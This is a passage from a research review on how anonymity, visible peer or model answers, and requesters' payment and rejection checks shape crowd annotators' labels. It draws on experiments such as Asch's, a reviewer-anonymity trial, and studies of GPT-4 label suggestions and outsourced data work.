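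Fact-checkers could also choose their tweets. In the pilot, Democrats were three times as likely to check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, and Republicans were one and a half times as likely to check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's. If aliases changed which tweets people were willing to check, the average quality of notes could have changed even if nobody would have judged any given tweet differently. Annotators usually get a fixed batch of texts, so someone who would have avoided a controversial tweet on Birdwatch has to label it, or skip it if the requester allows that.

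### Students with and without their names

A field experiment at a French business school randomly assigned anonymity. First-week students spent five days in a hackathon, where teams developed solutions to a set problem in higher education. The registered plan, *The influence of anonymity on joint problem-solving* (Mickeler et al., 2022), called for 739 students in teams of about five. A random number generator assigned students to teams, then assigned each team to one of two versions of an online platform. Students in 70 teams commented on each other's ideas under their full real names. Those in the other 78 teams used random pseudonyms made of an adjective and an animal, such as "happy zebra". The platforms were otherwise identical.

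Mickeler, Zunino and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymity and Peer-Feedback in Crowdsourcing*, found that anonymous students posted more feedback, but their comments were shorter, more negative and less constructive. Teams were also less likely to use the comments in their final proposals, and each student who commented put in less effort overall. The researchers suggest that people give feedback partly because they want it to help and partly because they want credit, and that anonymity changes both motives.

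Anonymous comments can be more negative without being less honest. A student who thinks a classmate's idea is hopeless may say so under a pseudonym like "happy zebra" but offer polite encouragement under a real name. The drop in effort is harder to explain as candour, but it doesn't have to mean that individual students became careless. Anonymity may have drawn in people who had little to say and would otherwise have kept quiet. The teams' reluctance to use anonymous comments is also ambiguous, because they could no longer tell whether advice came from someone whose judgement they trusted.

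This result conflicts with the Birdwatch findings on both quality and tone. One plausible reason is that the Birdwatch names lasted longer. A Birdwatch alias built up a public record that could follow its owner for years, while the students' pseudonyms were useful for only a week. The students had also just joined the school, so a thoughtful comment under a real name could impress their future classmates. Many crowd annotators resemble the anonymous students in that no colleague will credit them for a careful label. But an employer or requester may still check their work, which can give them a reason to be careful that the students lacked.

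### Reviewers who could not see each other's names

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial that comes closest to a comparison of annotation teams. The organisers of the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence randomly split papers and reviewers into two groups, and only reviewers in one group could see who else was reviewing the paper. Reviewers first scored papers independently, then read one another's reviews and discussed them in a typed forum, where they could revise their scores. After withdrawals and replacements, each group had 289 reviewers, with 322 papers in the anonymous group and 310 in the named one.

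Authors never learned who reviewed their papers in either group. The meta-reviewers who oversaw each discussion always knew who the reviewers were. The trial therefore changed only whether reviewers could see each other's identities.

| Outcome | Names hidden from peers | Names shown to peers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion posts per reviewer and paper | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.051 |
| Posts by senior reviewers | 0.49 | 0.40 | not tested separately |
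| Posts by junior reviewers | 0.58 | 0.57 | not tested separately |
| Mean seniority score of decisions | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Politeness of posts, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.71 | 0.72 |
| Comfort in expressing an opinion, from 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.10 | 0.33 |

Rastogi and colleagues calculated the seniority score from the 242 papers in each group that had both a senior reviewer (a professor or professional researcher) and a junior one (a postdoctoral researcher or graduate student). For each paper, they identified the reviewers whose scores before the discussion were closest to the final decision, meaning the highest score for an accepted paper and the lowest for a rejected one. They scored the paper +1 if these reviewers were all senior, −1 if they were all junior, and 0 if the ranks tied. With names hidden, seniors were closest to 96 decisions and juniors to 70, so the mean was (96 − 70)/242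 = 0.11. With names shown, the counts were 122 and 60, and the mean was 0.26.

Senior reviewers' views thus prevailed more often when their colleagues knew who they were. The meta-reviewers knew everyone's identity in both groups, so their own respect for rank cannot easily explain the difference. The evidence is still fairly weak. A p-value of 0.04 means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25, and the researchers examined seven questions, which makes at least one such result more likely. Seniors also wrote about 63% of the reviews in the named group and 60% in the anonymous one. This could account for part of the gap, because with more senior reviewers, more decisions would land closest to a senior's view even if nobody deferred to anyone.

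In this trial, senior reviewers posted more when their names were hidden, while juniors posted about equally often in both groups, although people who favour anonymous discussions often expect names to silence juniors. Rastogi and colleagues also found no sign that anonymity made discussions ruder, as people who favour names often expect. However, they measured politeness with a language model whose scores for the same post correlated only moderately from one run to the next (0.42). The reviewers also knew that the meta-reviewer could identify them, which gave even the anonymous group a reason to be polite.

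Reviewers' opinions about anonymity did not closely match their reported experience. In the survey after the conference, respondents weakly preferred hidden names and ranked reviewers' safety in expressing opinions as the most important consideration for the policy. Yet reviewers whose names were visible reported feeling slightly more comfortable than anonymous ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance and fewer than a quarter of reviewers responded. Twelve of 167 respondents, including some meta-reviewers, had experienced dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see each other's names, such as a reviewer passing names to an author who then applied pressure. Only one of the twelve said it had happened at this conference.

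The finding about rank matters most for annotation teams that settle disagreements by discussion, especially if professors and their students are on the same team. The trial provides much less evidence about labels that annotators give on their own. The reviewers' first scores are the closest equivalent, but both groups submitted them before learning, at the start of the discussion, whether colleagues would see their names.

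## Working alongside other annotators and seeing their answers

Annotators can affect each other's labels even if they never learn each other's names. An annotator may know that someone else is labelling the same texts, see that person's answers, or discuss the texts with them. These conditions often occur together, but their effects can differ. Knowing that a co-worker exists may make an annotator more careful, but it doesn't show what the co-worker thinks. An annotator who sees the co-worker's answer learns what they think, but usually not why. In a discussion, the annotator hears the reasons but may also have to defend a label to someone who disagrees.

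Psychologists distinguish between normative influence, which is conforming to gain approval or avoid a penalty, and informational influence, which is conforming because other people's answers look like evidence. An annotator who marks a joke toxic after four colleagues have done so may want to avoid an argument, or may suspect that the joke contains a slur they didn't recognise. In the first case, the label differs from the annotator's private judgement, but in the second the judgement itself has changed, and hiding the annotator's name would not reverse that.

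### Judging lines in company

The best-known experiments on conformity tested judgments of line length rather than text. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes how seven to nine students sat in a room and said aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one of them was a real participant. The others worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 participants gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never went along with the majority's wrong answer.

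Participants erred on 3.6% of trials against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but larger majorities added little. One ally who answered correctly cut errors to a quarter, and even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority reduced the error rate to 9%. If labelling works similarly, an annotator who sees three identical labels is under much more pressure than one who sees only one label, and one dissenting label on the screen could relieve most of that pressure.

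In interviews afterwards, some participants who had yielded said they had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. All who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason not to rely on annotators' own reports of whether colleagues swayed them.

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, published in the same year, Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences by making answers anonymous. Some of their 101 students sat with three accomplices and answered aloud, as in Asch's version. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while an assistant controlled lights that supposedly showed what three other students had chosen. Each student made 36 judgements, and the other three answers were wrong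 on 24 of them. In some versions, students wrote down their own answer before they learned anyone else's.

| Situation | What the student wrote down first | Average errors that matched the others' (out of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | nothing | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | nothing | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a reward for the best groups | nothing | 12.47 |
| Anonymous | answer on an erasable pad | 3.90 |
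| Anonymous | answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 |
| Face to face | answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 |
| Anonymous | answer on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 |
| Face to face | answer on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 |

Making answers anonymous to the other students reduced the average number of errors by 1.16, or about one in six. Most of the conformity remained, since people who judged the lines alone averaged well under one error. Deutsch and Gerard attribute the remainder to informational influence, but some of it was probably normative, because their questionnaires showed that many students in the anonymous version hadn't realised that the others couldn't tell whose answer was whose.

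The group reward had a much larger effect. Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the five groups with the fewest errors, and conformity more than doubled, even though every wrong answer hurt the group's chances of winning. Seven of the 15 students offered the reward mentioned feeling obligated to the others, compared with none of those who weren't offered it. The result fits the social identity account of anonymity, which predicts that anonymous people will follow a group closely if they feel part of it.

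Writing down an answer first reduced conformity far more than anonymity did. The unsigned sheet worked at least as well as the signed one, although the students knew that nobody would collect it. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students still felt others could see what they had written, because the erasable pad worked less well. For labelling, whether annotators answer before seeing other answers may therefore matter more than whether the answers carry names. In the invented team whose labels carry names, colleagues can open the file only after everyone has submitted the day's labels, so nobody sees another answer to a post before giving their own. They can still use Monday's file to predict what their colleagues will think of a similar joke on Tuesday.

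Toxicity labels, unlike line lengths, often have no obviously correct answer. The experiment made the line judgements slightly less certain in half of the trials by removing the lines before anyone answered, and face-to-face errors rose from 3.00 to 4.08 out of 12. People seem to rely on others more when they are less sure, so annotators would conform more on ambiguous posts than on clear ones. However, Deutsch and Gerard also expected that people who realise everyone finds a judgement difficult will trust the others no more than themselves. They had no data on this, so we can't use the line experiments to predict how often annotators would conform on a mild joke.

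### Expecting to meet a co-worker

In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) ran an experiment that partly separates the effect of knowing about a co-worker from the effect of interacting with one. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to tell huskies from malamutes in photographs (388 workers), read licence plates (382) and transcribe audio clips of about five seconds (250). Each worker did four tasks alone and two with a partner, and which came first was random. For each paired task, both partners first answered alone, then entered a chat room where they saw each other's answer, had two minutes to discuss the task and could change their own answers.

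Workers' answers before the chat show the effect of expecting a partner. Workers who knew they would discuss a dog photograph spent an average of 21.4 seconds on it, compared with 16.3 seconds for workers who did the same task alone. They also took slightly longer over licence plates and audio clips, but chance could explain those differences. The extra time did not reliably improve their answers. Accuracy before the chat improved significantly only for audio, where the increase in time was not significant.

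These workers expected to explain their answer to somebody whose opinion they did not yet know. According to Lerner and Tetlock's review, accountability makes people think hardest in conditions close to these. Most crowd annotators only know, or assume, that strangers are labelling the same texts and that no discussion will follow. This probably has a weaker effect than the one Ho and Yin measured. Their result also concerns effort and accuracy on images and audio, so it does not show whether expecting a discussion would change which label people give to a text.

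### Seeing what others have answered

Seeing other annotators' answers can make people work harder. In *Motivating crowds using social facilitation and social transparency*, Huang and Fu (2013) found that workers labelling images produced more labels when they could compare theirs with another worker's, and still more when the workers also shared demographic information with each other. Huang and Fu's *Don't hide in the crowd!* (2013) concludes more broadly in its subtitle that greater social transparency between peer workers "improves crowdsourcing outcomes".

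The increase in the number of labels measures effort, but it doesn't show whether the labels became more accurate or more like the other worker's. More labels may well be better for a requester who wants a list of everything in a photograph. In a toxicity task, annotators give each post one label, so extra effort could only mean closer reading. An annotator who can see a colleague's answer might equally read less closely and copy it.

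*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a large experiment on a news site where readers voted comments up or down. The researchers randomly gave some new comments one artificial up-vote and others one artificial down-vote, and left the rest alone. The first reader to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to vote it up, and these comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. The artificial down-votes had no comparable lasting effect, because other readers offset them with up-votes.

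Random assignment makes comment quality an unlikely explanation for this result. Readers saw a score without any discussion, so the experiment isolates the effect of a visible earlier judgement better than most. But an up-vote expresses approval rather than assigning a category as a label does, and readers could choose not to vote. Still, the difference between up-votes and down-votes suggests a risk when annotators can see earlier labels. A mistaken "not toxic" might spread more easily than a mistaken "toxic", or the reverse, and the errors would not cancel out.

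Seeing other people's answers can also improve accuracy, especially if the answers come with reasons. Ho and Yin describe earlier work by Drapeau and colleagues, who asked workers to label an item, justify the label and then reconsider it after reading an argument for a different answer. This greatly improved the answers without any live conversation. Like the students with the sheets of paper, the workers answered on their own before seeing anyone else's answer.

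*Collab* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for marking signs of manipulation in deepfake videos that is also designed to limit conformity. It combines the regions that different users have marked and shows them on the video, but hides individual users' reasons until someone hovers over them. In a seven-day study with 90 people, users of the full tool were right 88.1% of the time, compared with 79.7% for users of a version that did not combine the marks. They were also more accurate than users of a version that hid other people's marks. These videos have a correct answer, and a peer's mark can direct attention to a flaw that a viewer overlooked. On a post that divides reasonable people, there may be no flaw to find, and the same display could just show annotators which answer is more popular.

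### Discussion and agreement

Ho and Yin's workers had significantly lower error rates on all three kinds of task after they entered the chat room. In the chat logs, workers explained their answers and solved the harder items together. Combining individual answers by majority vote did not achieve the same result. Most workers mislabelled roughly 20% of the dog photographs when working alone, compared with about 10% after discussion, so recruiting more workers to label alone could not have corrected those errors. The benefit did not carry over to later tasks that the workers did alone.

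Workers in the chat room both saw a partner's answer and discussed it, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the conversation. Every item also had a correct answer, which earned a bonus, so a worker who gave way to a better-informed partner improved the data. There is no answer key for labeling a mild joke about immigrants, so researchers couldn't use one to check whether an annotator who gave way had learned something or had only been outtalked.

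*Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which annotators labelled 11,973 comments from news sites for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and moral outrage. The researchers hired the annotators part-time for ten weeks and trained them in two groups of four. Each group then met a researcher online every week to discuss difficult examples and the previous week's results. Seven annotators completed the closing survey.

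The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if annotators agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. They compared their scores with those of an earlier dataset of similar size, which crowd workers had labelled from a template without feedback.

| Quality | Crowd labelling | Teams with weekly meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Constructiveness | 0.314 | 0.435 |
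| Curiosity | 0.193 | 0.625 |
| Empathy | 0.217 | 0.442 |
| Alienation | 0.309 | 0.544 |
| Moral outrage | 0.300 | 0.532 |

Agreement was 0.248 higher on average in the teams than in the crowd. The meetings may have contributed to this, but the teams also differed from the crowd in their selection, training and pay, and the researchers did not assign anyone at random. Better definitions could also explain part of the difference. The researchers refined the definitions between two pilot studies with crowd workers, and the range of alpha scores rose from 0.09–0.25 to 0.12–0.43 without any meetings. The annotators' similar politics may also have helped them agree, since none of those who described their views placed themselves at the centre or on the right.

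Higher agreement can reflect shared understanding. If one annotator counts any question as curiosity and another counts only sincere ones, a ten-minute conversation can remove hundreds of pointless disagreements. Team members described such benefits, and one reported that hearing colleagues' approaches helped with difficult comments. But another wrote that it was difficult to return to labels that were "consistent with the team as a whole", which could mean either that the concept had become clearer or that the annotator wanted to fit in. Annotators may also have deferred to the client, since a researcher ran the meetings. In addition, the group that combined speed with good agreement received a raise.

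Copying can raise agreement just as easily, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each of five annotators, working alone, has a 40% chance of finding a certain kind of post toxic. All five will give the same label about 9% of the time. Now let the other four see the first annotator's label, and suppose that each copies it half of the time and otherwise decides alone. If the first label is "toxic", each of the others has a 70% chance of giving the same label. If it is "not toxic", the chance is 80%. All five now agree

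$$0.4 \times 0.7^4 + 0.6 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.34,$$

or 34% of the time. The average share of "toxic" labels is still 40%, and nobody understands the posts any better. However, the majority label now matches the first annotator's label 95% of the time, up from 70%. The requester has paid for five opinions and received not much more than one, in a dataset that looks much more reliable than before.

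Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that alpha measures agreement among annotators, not the quality of their labels. Their annotators labelled individually between meetings, so outright copying is unlikely. If annotators deferred to one another, it is more plausible that they learned in the meetings which readings their group would accept.

### A model's suggestion in place of a colleague's answer

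Many annotators now see a language model's answer before they give their own. Requesters use these suggestions, called pre-annotations, in the hope of saving time. Deutsch and Gerard pointed out in 1955 that people may also revise a judgement when a measuring or computing machine gives a different result, and that this could hardly count as normative influence. A model does not form an opinion of the annotator, so researchers can use its suggestions to study how far a visible answer can change labels when no colleague is involved.

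In subjective text labelling, seeing suggested labels can shift annotators' choices considerably. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 crowd workers and two collections of quotations from community conversations. In the main part, workers read 200 quotations about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York and chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust or the influence of family and friends. Five workers labelled each quotation. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as a list of suggested tags, a list of tags "from AI", or highlighted options on the form.

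Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the form displayed them. All five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without help and 38% when the form highlighted them. The distribution of themes also changed. The number of quotations in which a majority found that someone had based a vaccine decision on data rose from four without suggestions to 19 with a list of suggested labels, which would give a researcher a different picture of why people in New York got vaccinated.

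Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the whole shift. Workers who saw suggestions spent longer on each quotation than those who didn't, though they also answered an extra question about the suggestions. Both groups failed about the same number of comprehension checks. Workers with suggestions also felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. If so, GPT-4's reading had become part of their private judgement, which is what informational influence would produce.

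Telling workers that the tags came from AI made little difference to how helpful they found them, and agreement with GPT-4 was high whether or not they were told. This suggests that a tag doesn't need a human source to be persuasive. A colleague's answer might still have a different effect, since no group saw the tags under a colleague's name. Workers in such a group might have trusted the tags more, or accepted them to be polite. A model's suggestion also has some social meaning because the requester chose to display it, and annotators who already try to guess what the requester wants may take it as a strong clue.

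Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) found a similar convergence in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, where the same annotators labelled online comments about housing, first on their own and then by correcting a model's labels. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the distribution of labels changed significantly. Practice could account for some of the agreement, since the assisted round always came second. But the model's own labels did not shift in the same way between rounds, so the comments themselves are less likely to have caused the change.

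Suggestions can also appear to improve accuracy when annotators are simply accepting them. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from before today's chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned 21 students to label tweets with no suggestions, suggestions from a fixed model, or suggestions from a regularly updated model. On a set of tweets that experts had also labelled, students without suggestions were right 71% of the time and had an agreement score of 0.48, on a scale similar to alpha. Students with suggestions from the fixed model were right 91% of the time and scored 0.78. However, the researchers had trained that model on the experts' labels, and its suggestions matched the experts' on 97% of these tweets. A student who accepted all of them without reading the tweets would have beaten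 all three groups' averages. The researchers excluded one student from the updated-model group who had accepted nearly every suggestion in less than a second each.

People's attitude to the source affects how often they accept its mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked automation. Participants also accepted more errors when they had to correct each figure they rejected. This was a factual task, but similar effects are plausible among colleagues. An annotator may check a respected colleague's label less closely than a stranger's, and may let a doubtful label stand to avoid explaining an objection.

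## Pressure from those who pay, reject and monitor

A requester can refuse to pay for a label they dislike, so even an annotator who works alone and never sees anyone else's answers has a reason to care what the requester expects. The strength of that reason depends on how the platform or employer checks labels and what happens to people who fail the checks.

### What a rejection costs

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a worker whose task is rejected loses the fee. The rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, the share of submitted tasks that requesters have accepted, and many requesters admit only workers above a certain rate. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) cites recommended thresholds that range from 95% with 500 approved tasks to 99% with about 2,500.

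A high approval-rate threshold is hardest on newcomers. Someone who has completed 100 tasks and had two rejected has a rate of 98%, and needs another 100 approvals in a row to reach 99%. For someone with 5,000 completed tasks, two more rejections hardly change the rate. A new worker who gives an unpopular label may lose a few cents for that task and weeks of access to better-paid tasks.

Requesters can pay, reject and monitor workers without knowing their names. Mechanical Turk sends a Worker ID with every submission, and requesters can give particular workers a score that determines whether they may take the next task. Researchers commonly delete the IDs before they analyse the data. Readers of the dataset then can't link a label to a worker, but the requester could do so when deciding whom to pay.

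In Huang and colleagues' survey, 51.3% of workers said they knew about the IDs but had not changed their behaviour. The question was about the risk that an ID could expose personal information. Workers who don't mind that risk may still choose labels with their approval rate in mind.

### How a platform decides that a label is wrong

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied outsourced data work in Latin America through 55 interviews, 210 instruction documents and their own observations. All three platforms they examined in Venezuela showed workers the same item again after some time and treated a changed answer as spam. The platforms also mixed in items that already had labels and counted any mismatch as an error. According to workers and earlier observations of Mechanical Turk, platforms also compare workers' answers and treat the most common one as correct.

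These checks affect labels differently. A repeated item favours no particular label, although it penalises a worker who has reconsidered. A hidden test item works well for asking what colour a flower is, but when the question is whether a post is hateful, the stored answer is the requester's opinion. One worker told Miceli and Posada that requesters would not count a call to kick Latinos out as hateful, that a Latino reader would see it differently, and that requesters marked such disagreements as mistakes. Comparing workers with each other gives someone with a minority view the same poor score as someone who clicked at random.

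Failing these checks can end a worker's income. The Venezuelan workers earned about 20 dollars a week and said the national minimum wage was about 1 dollar a month at the time. The platforms paid workers only once they had earned a minimum of 5 to 12 dollars, depending on the platform, and workers banned before that point lost the money. Every platform worker in the study reported frequent bans from tasks. Some groups of workers shared guides that helped members stay close to the majority's answers. The guides also translated English instructions into Spanish and explained the categories, so they may have raised agreement by improving understanding as well as by encouraging conformity.

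Instructions can leave workers unsure which answers are safe. In one set, the requester said they valued workers' "individual opinion", but also warned that people who gave low-quality responses would be "banned and not paid". A worker with an unusual opinion could only guess whether it would be valued or treated as low quality.

### How agreement can rise while labels get worse

Suppose that 40% of annotators privately find a post offensive and 60% do not. Everyone expects the majority to say "not offensive", and half of those who find the post offensive report that answer to be safe. The reported share of "offensive" labels falls to 20%. Two annotators chosen at random agree if both say "offensive" or both say "not offensive", so the chance that they agree rises from

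$$0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.68.$$

All the labels matched the annotators' private judgements before, but now one in five does not. A requester who judges quality by agreement would still see an improvement. With five annotators per post, the chance of an "offensive" majority drops from 32% to 6%.

Paying annotators for agreement puts more pressure on dissenters as others give in. Suppose each annotator earns 5 cents for matching another annotator chosen at random. While everyone is honest, "offensive" pays 2 cents on average and "not offensive" pays 3. After half of the minority switches to "not offensive", the averages are 1 cent and 4 cents, so each remaining dissenter would gain 3 cents by switching instead of 1. Someone who chooses "not offensive" without reading the post also earns 4 cents on average. This scheme penalises honest minority answers, which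 some other payment schemes are designed to reward.

Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. If half the posts in a batch are like this one and everyone labels the other half "offensive", the same concealment raises alpha from about 0.43 to 0.67.

In this example, most annotators find the post inoffensive, so a large enough panel would produce the same reference label either way. But annotators can be wrong about what the majority thinks. If 60% privately found the post offensive, everyone expected most others to find it inoffensive, and half of the offended annotators hid their view, only 30% would report "offensive". The reference label would change, yet agreement would rise from 0.52 to 0.58.

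### Asking annotators to predict the majority

Some researchers have openly asked annotators to give the answer they expect from others. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) summarises an experiment by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) in which crowd workers marked statements on controversial topics as "neutral" or "opinionated". Workers with strong opinions gave biased labels, even if they were experienced. The researchers then asked workers to choose the label they believed most other workers would choose, a method called social projection, and this made the labels more consistent.

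The experiment is direct evidence that thinking about the majority changes the text labels people report. It doesn't show how often workers think about the majority without being asked, or whether fear of rejection makes them do so more often.

Whether the more consistent labels are also better depends on what the requester wants to know. Supporters of a cause may not notice that a statement takes their side, and imagining other readers may help them notice. That would be useful to a requester who wants to know how a statement is worded. But a requester who wants to know how many people a post offends would lose that information. If all the annotators in the earlier example answered the projection question, they would all say "not offensive", and the data would not show that 40% of them were offended.

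An agreement check gives workers a reason to predict other people's answers without telling them to. The projection instruction asks for this in writing, so later users of the dataset can at least see that the labels are predictions about other people.

### What crowd workers say they do

Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine American workers on Mechanical Turk about how they decide whether a tweet is hate speech. Most put the requester's instructions ahead of their own views, mainly because they wanted to be paid. One followed the rules even when they disagreed with them. Another called being subjective "a big no-no" because many requesters refuse to pay for it. A third said past tasks had "conditioned" them to assume that true hate speech involves calls to violence, which suggests that one requester's standards can affect the labels another receives.

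Some workers resisted this pressure. One with more than four years on the platform felt secure enough to take an independent view, and dropped tasks that conflicted with their values. The worker who followed rules they disagreed with also said they sometimes put their own values first and got into trouble for it.

Annotators can apply a definition they disagree with without hiding their judgement. If a requester defines hate speech as threats, an annotator who would define it more broadly can still report truthfully which tweets contain threats. Annotators have more reason to guess what the requester wants when the definition is left open. Even then, one interviewee said they would use their own idea of hate speech, and another said they would normally message the requester for more guidance, because requesters who gave too little had rejected their work.

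The interviews probably understate how often workers resist. Workers needed at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95% to take part, so those who often defied requesters may already have lost access to such work.

The same research compared labels from 109 other workers with labels the researchers had agreed on themselves. Workers who scored higher on a questionnaire about moral integrity, roughly the wish to act on one's principles, matched the researchers' labels less often (a correlation of −0.61). Hettiachchi and colleagues argue that workers had to suppress their values to give the expected labels. A simpler explanation is that workers with higher scores also marked more tweets as hate speech (a correlation of 0.57). The researchers had found no hate speech in 90 of the 140 tweets, so workers who flagged tweets freely would tend to disagree with them more often. The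 study did not vary the threat of rejection, so it can't show whether that threat changed any labels.

In Huang and colleagues' survey of a larger group of American workers, 79.6% said they would answer a question untruthfully if it felt like a violation of privacy, and 17.1% said they would if they worried that the answer might be used against them. They most often answered untruthfully about their age, gender and education. These results fit the survey research on sensitive questions, but they don't show that the same people give false labels to texts.

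*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, makes the stronger claim that in the Global South, the threat of non-payment forces workers to suppress their own cultural truths and guess "what the requester wants". It cites three studies but gives no measured change in labels to support the claim. One of the three, by Miceli and Posada, uses that last phrase in a note on how it analysed instruction documents, to describe how workers "are prompted to think". It did not measure labels, so it can't show how many labels such guessing changed. Judging by their titles, the other two studies concern low-income women's experiences of crowd work and aspirations in data annotation.

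Workers' accounts make the claim plausible. People in different countries and on different platforms describe the same incentive, and many say they act on it. But the accounts don't show which workers hid their own judgement and which accepted the requester's definition, and they include no rate that a researcher could use to correct a dataset.

### Employees and their supervisors

Managed annotation firms hire annotators as staff and sell the labels to clients. At the Argentine firm that Miceli and Posada call Alamo, annotators earned the legal minimum wage, about $1.70 an hour in 2019, so they did not lose pay over a single disputed label. But the firm measured each person's output and sometimes shared workers' scores with clients.

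Supervision at Alamo began before labelling, when teams met for what a quality analyst called "criteria alignment", to make sure that everyone thought in the same way. Reviewers and team leaders then checked the labels and contacted the client if the instructions were unclear. Most platform workers in the study had no way to send feedback to requesters. When a platform worker's reading differs from the client's, they may only see their accuracy score fall, without the explanation a supervisor could give an employee.

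Most of the Alamo workers said they would follow the client's interpretation when they were unsure, because the client knew what the system was for. This is informational influence, but they also had practical reasons to comply. Alamo recruited people from poor neighbourhoods, and a project manager said it preferred not to hire candidates who could find work elsewhere. Managers also encouraged staff to think about what the client might want. Workers in that position may find it hard to tell whether they agree with the client or are just used to going along.

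In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) also found that the interests and priorities of people above the annotators strongly shaped how annotators interpreted images. They drew on 24 interviews and fieldwork at annotation firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia. They chose firms with a clear hierarchy and workers from vulnerable groups partly because they expected tensions over power to be more visible there, so other workplaces may differ. Labelling images also gives annotators less room to reveal a political opinion than labelling hateful posts does.

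More detailed evidence on contracts comes from social media moderators, whose work resembles labelling because they decide whether posts break a platform's rules. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five moderators in Kenya and Nigeria use European data protection law to request their records from two outsourcing companies, Sama and Teleperformance. Four of the five received a contract or a similar document. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly salary for reaching targets that the contracts did not specify. One moderator with a monthly salary of 30,000 Kenyan shillings could earn a bonus of up to 6,000. Contracts were short-term, and Sama renewed one for only a week.

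The moderators described constant monitoring, but said they never received their evaluation scores or an explanation of how the company calculated them. In reply to one request, Teleperformance said that some time after an employee left, it deleted records including performance reviews, office camera footage, building entry logs and browsing history.

A hidden score gives moderators no chance to explain their decisions, so it lacks one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for careful thought. Moderators might still read more closely because of the score, or they might choose whichever decision seems least likely to attract a reviewer's attention. Contracts and personnel files can't show which they did. The five moderators were also co-authors of the study and belonged to a group that had formed a union, and the study doesn't present them as representative of others. But the clauses about bonuses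 come from the companies' own documents.

Two of the moderators also received copies of confidentiality agreements with Sama. The agreements covered any information about the company's operations and lasted for five years after the contract ended. Tighanimine and colleagues point out that they prevent workers from discussing their tasks and the standards used to judge them. If such agreements are common, researchers will find it hard to learn how firms score labels, and a dataset's description is unlikely to mention it.

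### Why requesters check

Requesters have good reason to worry about careless work. Huang and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rate of 97%, but still had to drop 59 of their 207 survey responses as spam or incomplete. They found that written answers made spam easiest to spot. A click on "not toxic" gives a requester much less evidence of careful work, because it looks the same whether or not the annotator read the post.

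Huang and colleagues also cite research in favour of strict conditions. Kummerfeld (2021) found that response quality was significantly lower among workers with approval rates below 99% or fewer than about 2,500 approved tasks. This supports using approval rates to select workers, but it doesn't show that the threat of rejection makes anyone more careful. Snow and colleagues (2008) come closer to testing that, with their finding that paying only after approving the work sometimes improved its quality.

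Some checks change what workers do without improving their work. When a task had a minimum response time, 41.5% of the workers in the survey said they did other things until they could submit it. If most posts are harmless, an agreement check can also miss annotators who click "not toxic" without reading, because their labels will usually match those of careful annotators.

Managers of annotation firms give another reason for supervision. A manager in Bulgaria told Miceli and Posada that workers make mistakes less because they are lazy than because they interpret the same requirements differently. Consistency can also matter for safety. Trainers at one platform warned workers that if they labelled a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car might treat it as one and crash into it. Teaching workers to label police cars the same way doesn't hide their honest opinions.

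The case for checks is therefore strongest for items with a clear answer, which toxicity tasks also contain. An annotator who marks a plain weather report as toxic probably hasn't read it, and a requester can reject that label without penalising an unpopular view. However, hidden test items work because annotators can't tell them from the rest, so an annotator who knows that some posts are tests may treat a mild joke about immigrants as a test and give the answer they think the requester counts as correct.

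## Cues in the task about who is asking and who is answering

An annotator who wants to give the label the requester expects must guess what that label is. The instructions may leave this open, but the task usually contains other clues, such as its title, the name of the organisation behind it and any questions before the first text. These clues can also influence annotators who do not fear rejection and want to help.

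### Demand characteristics

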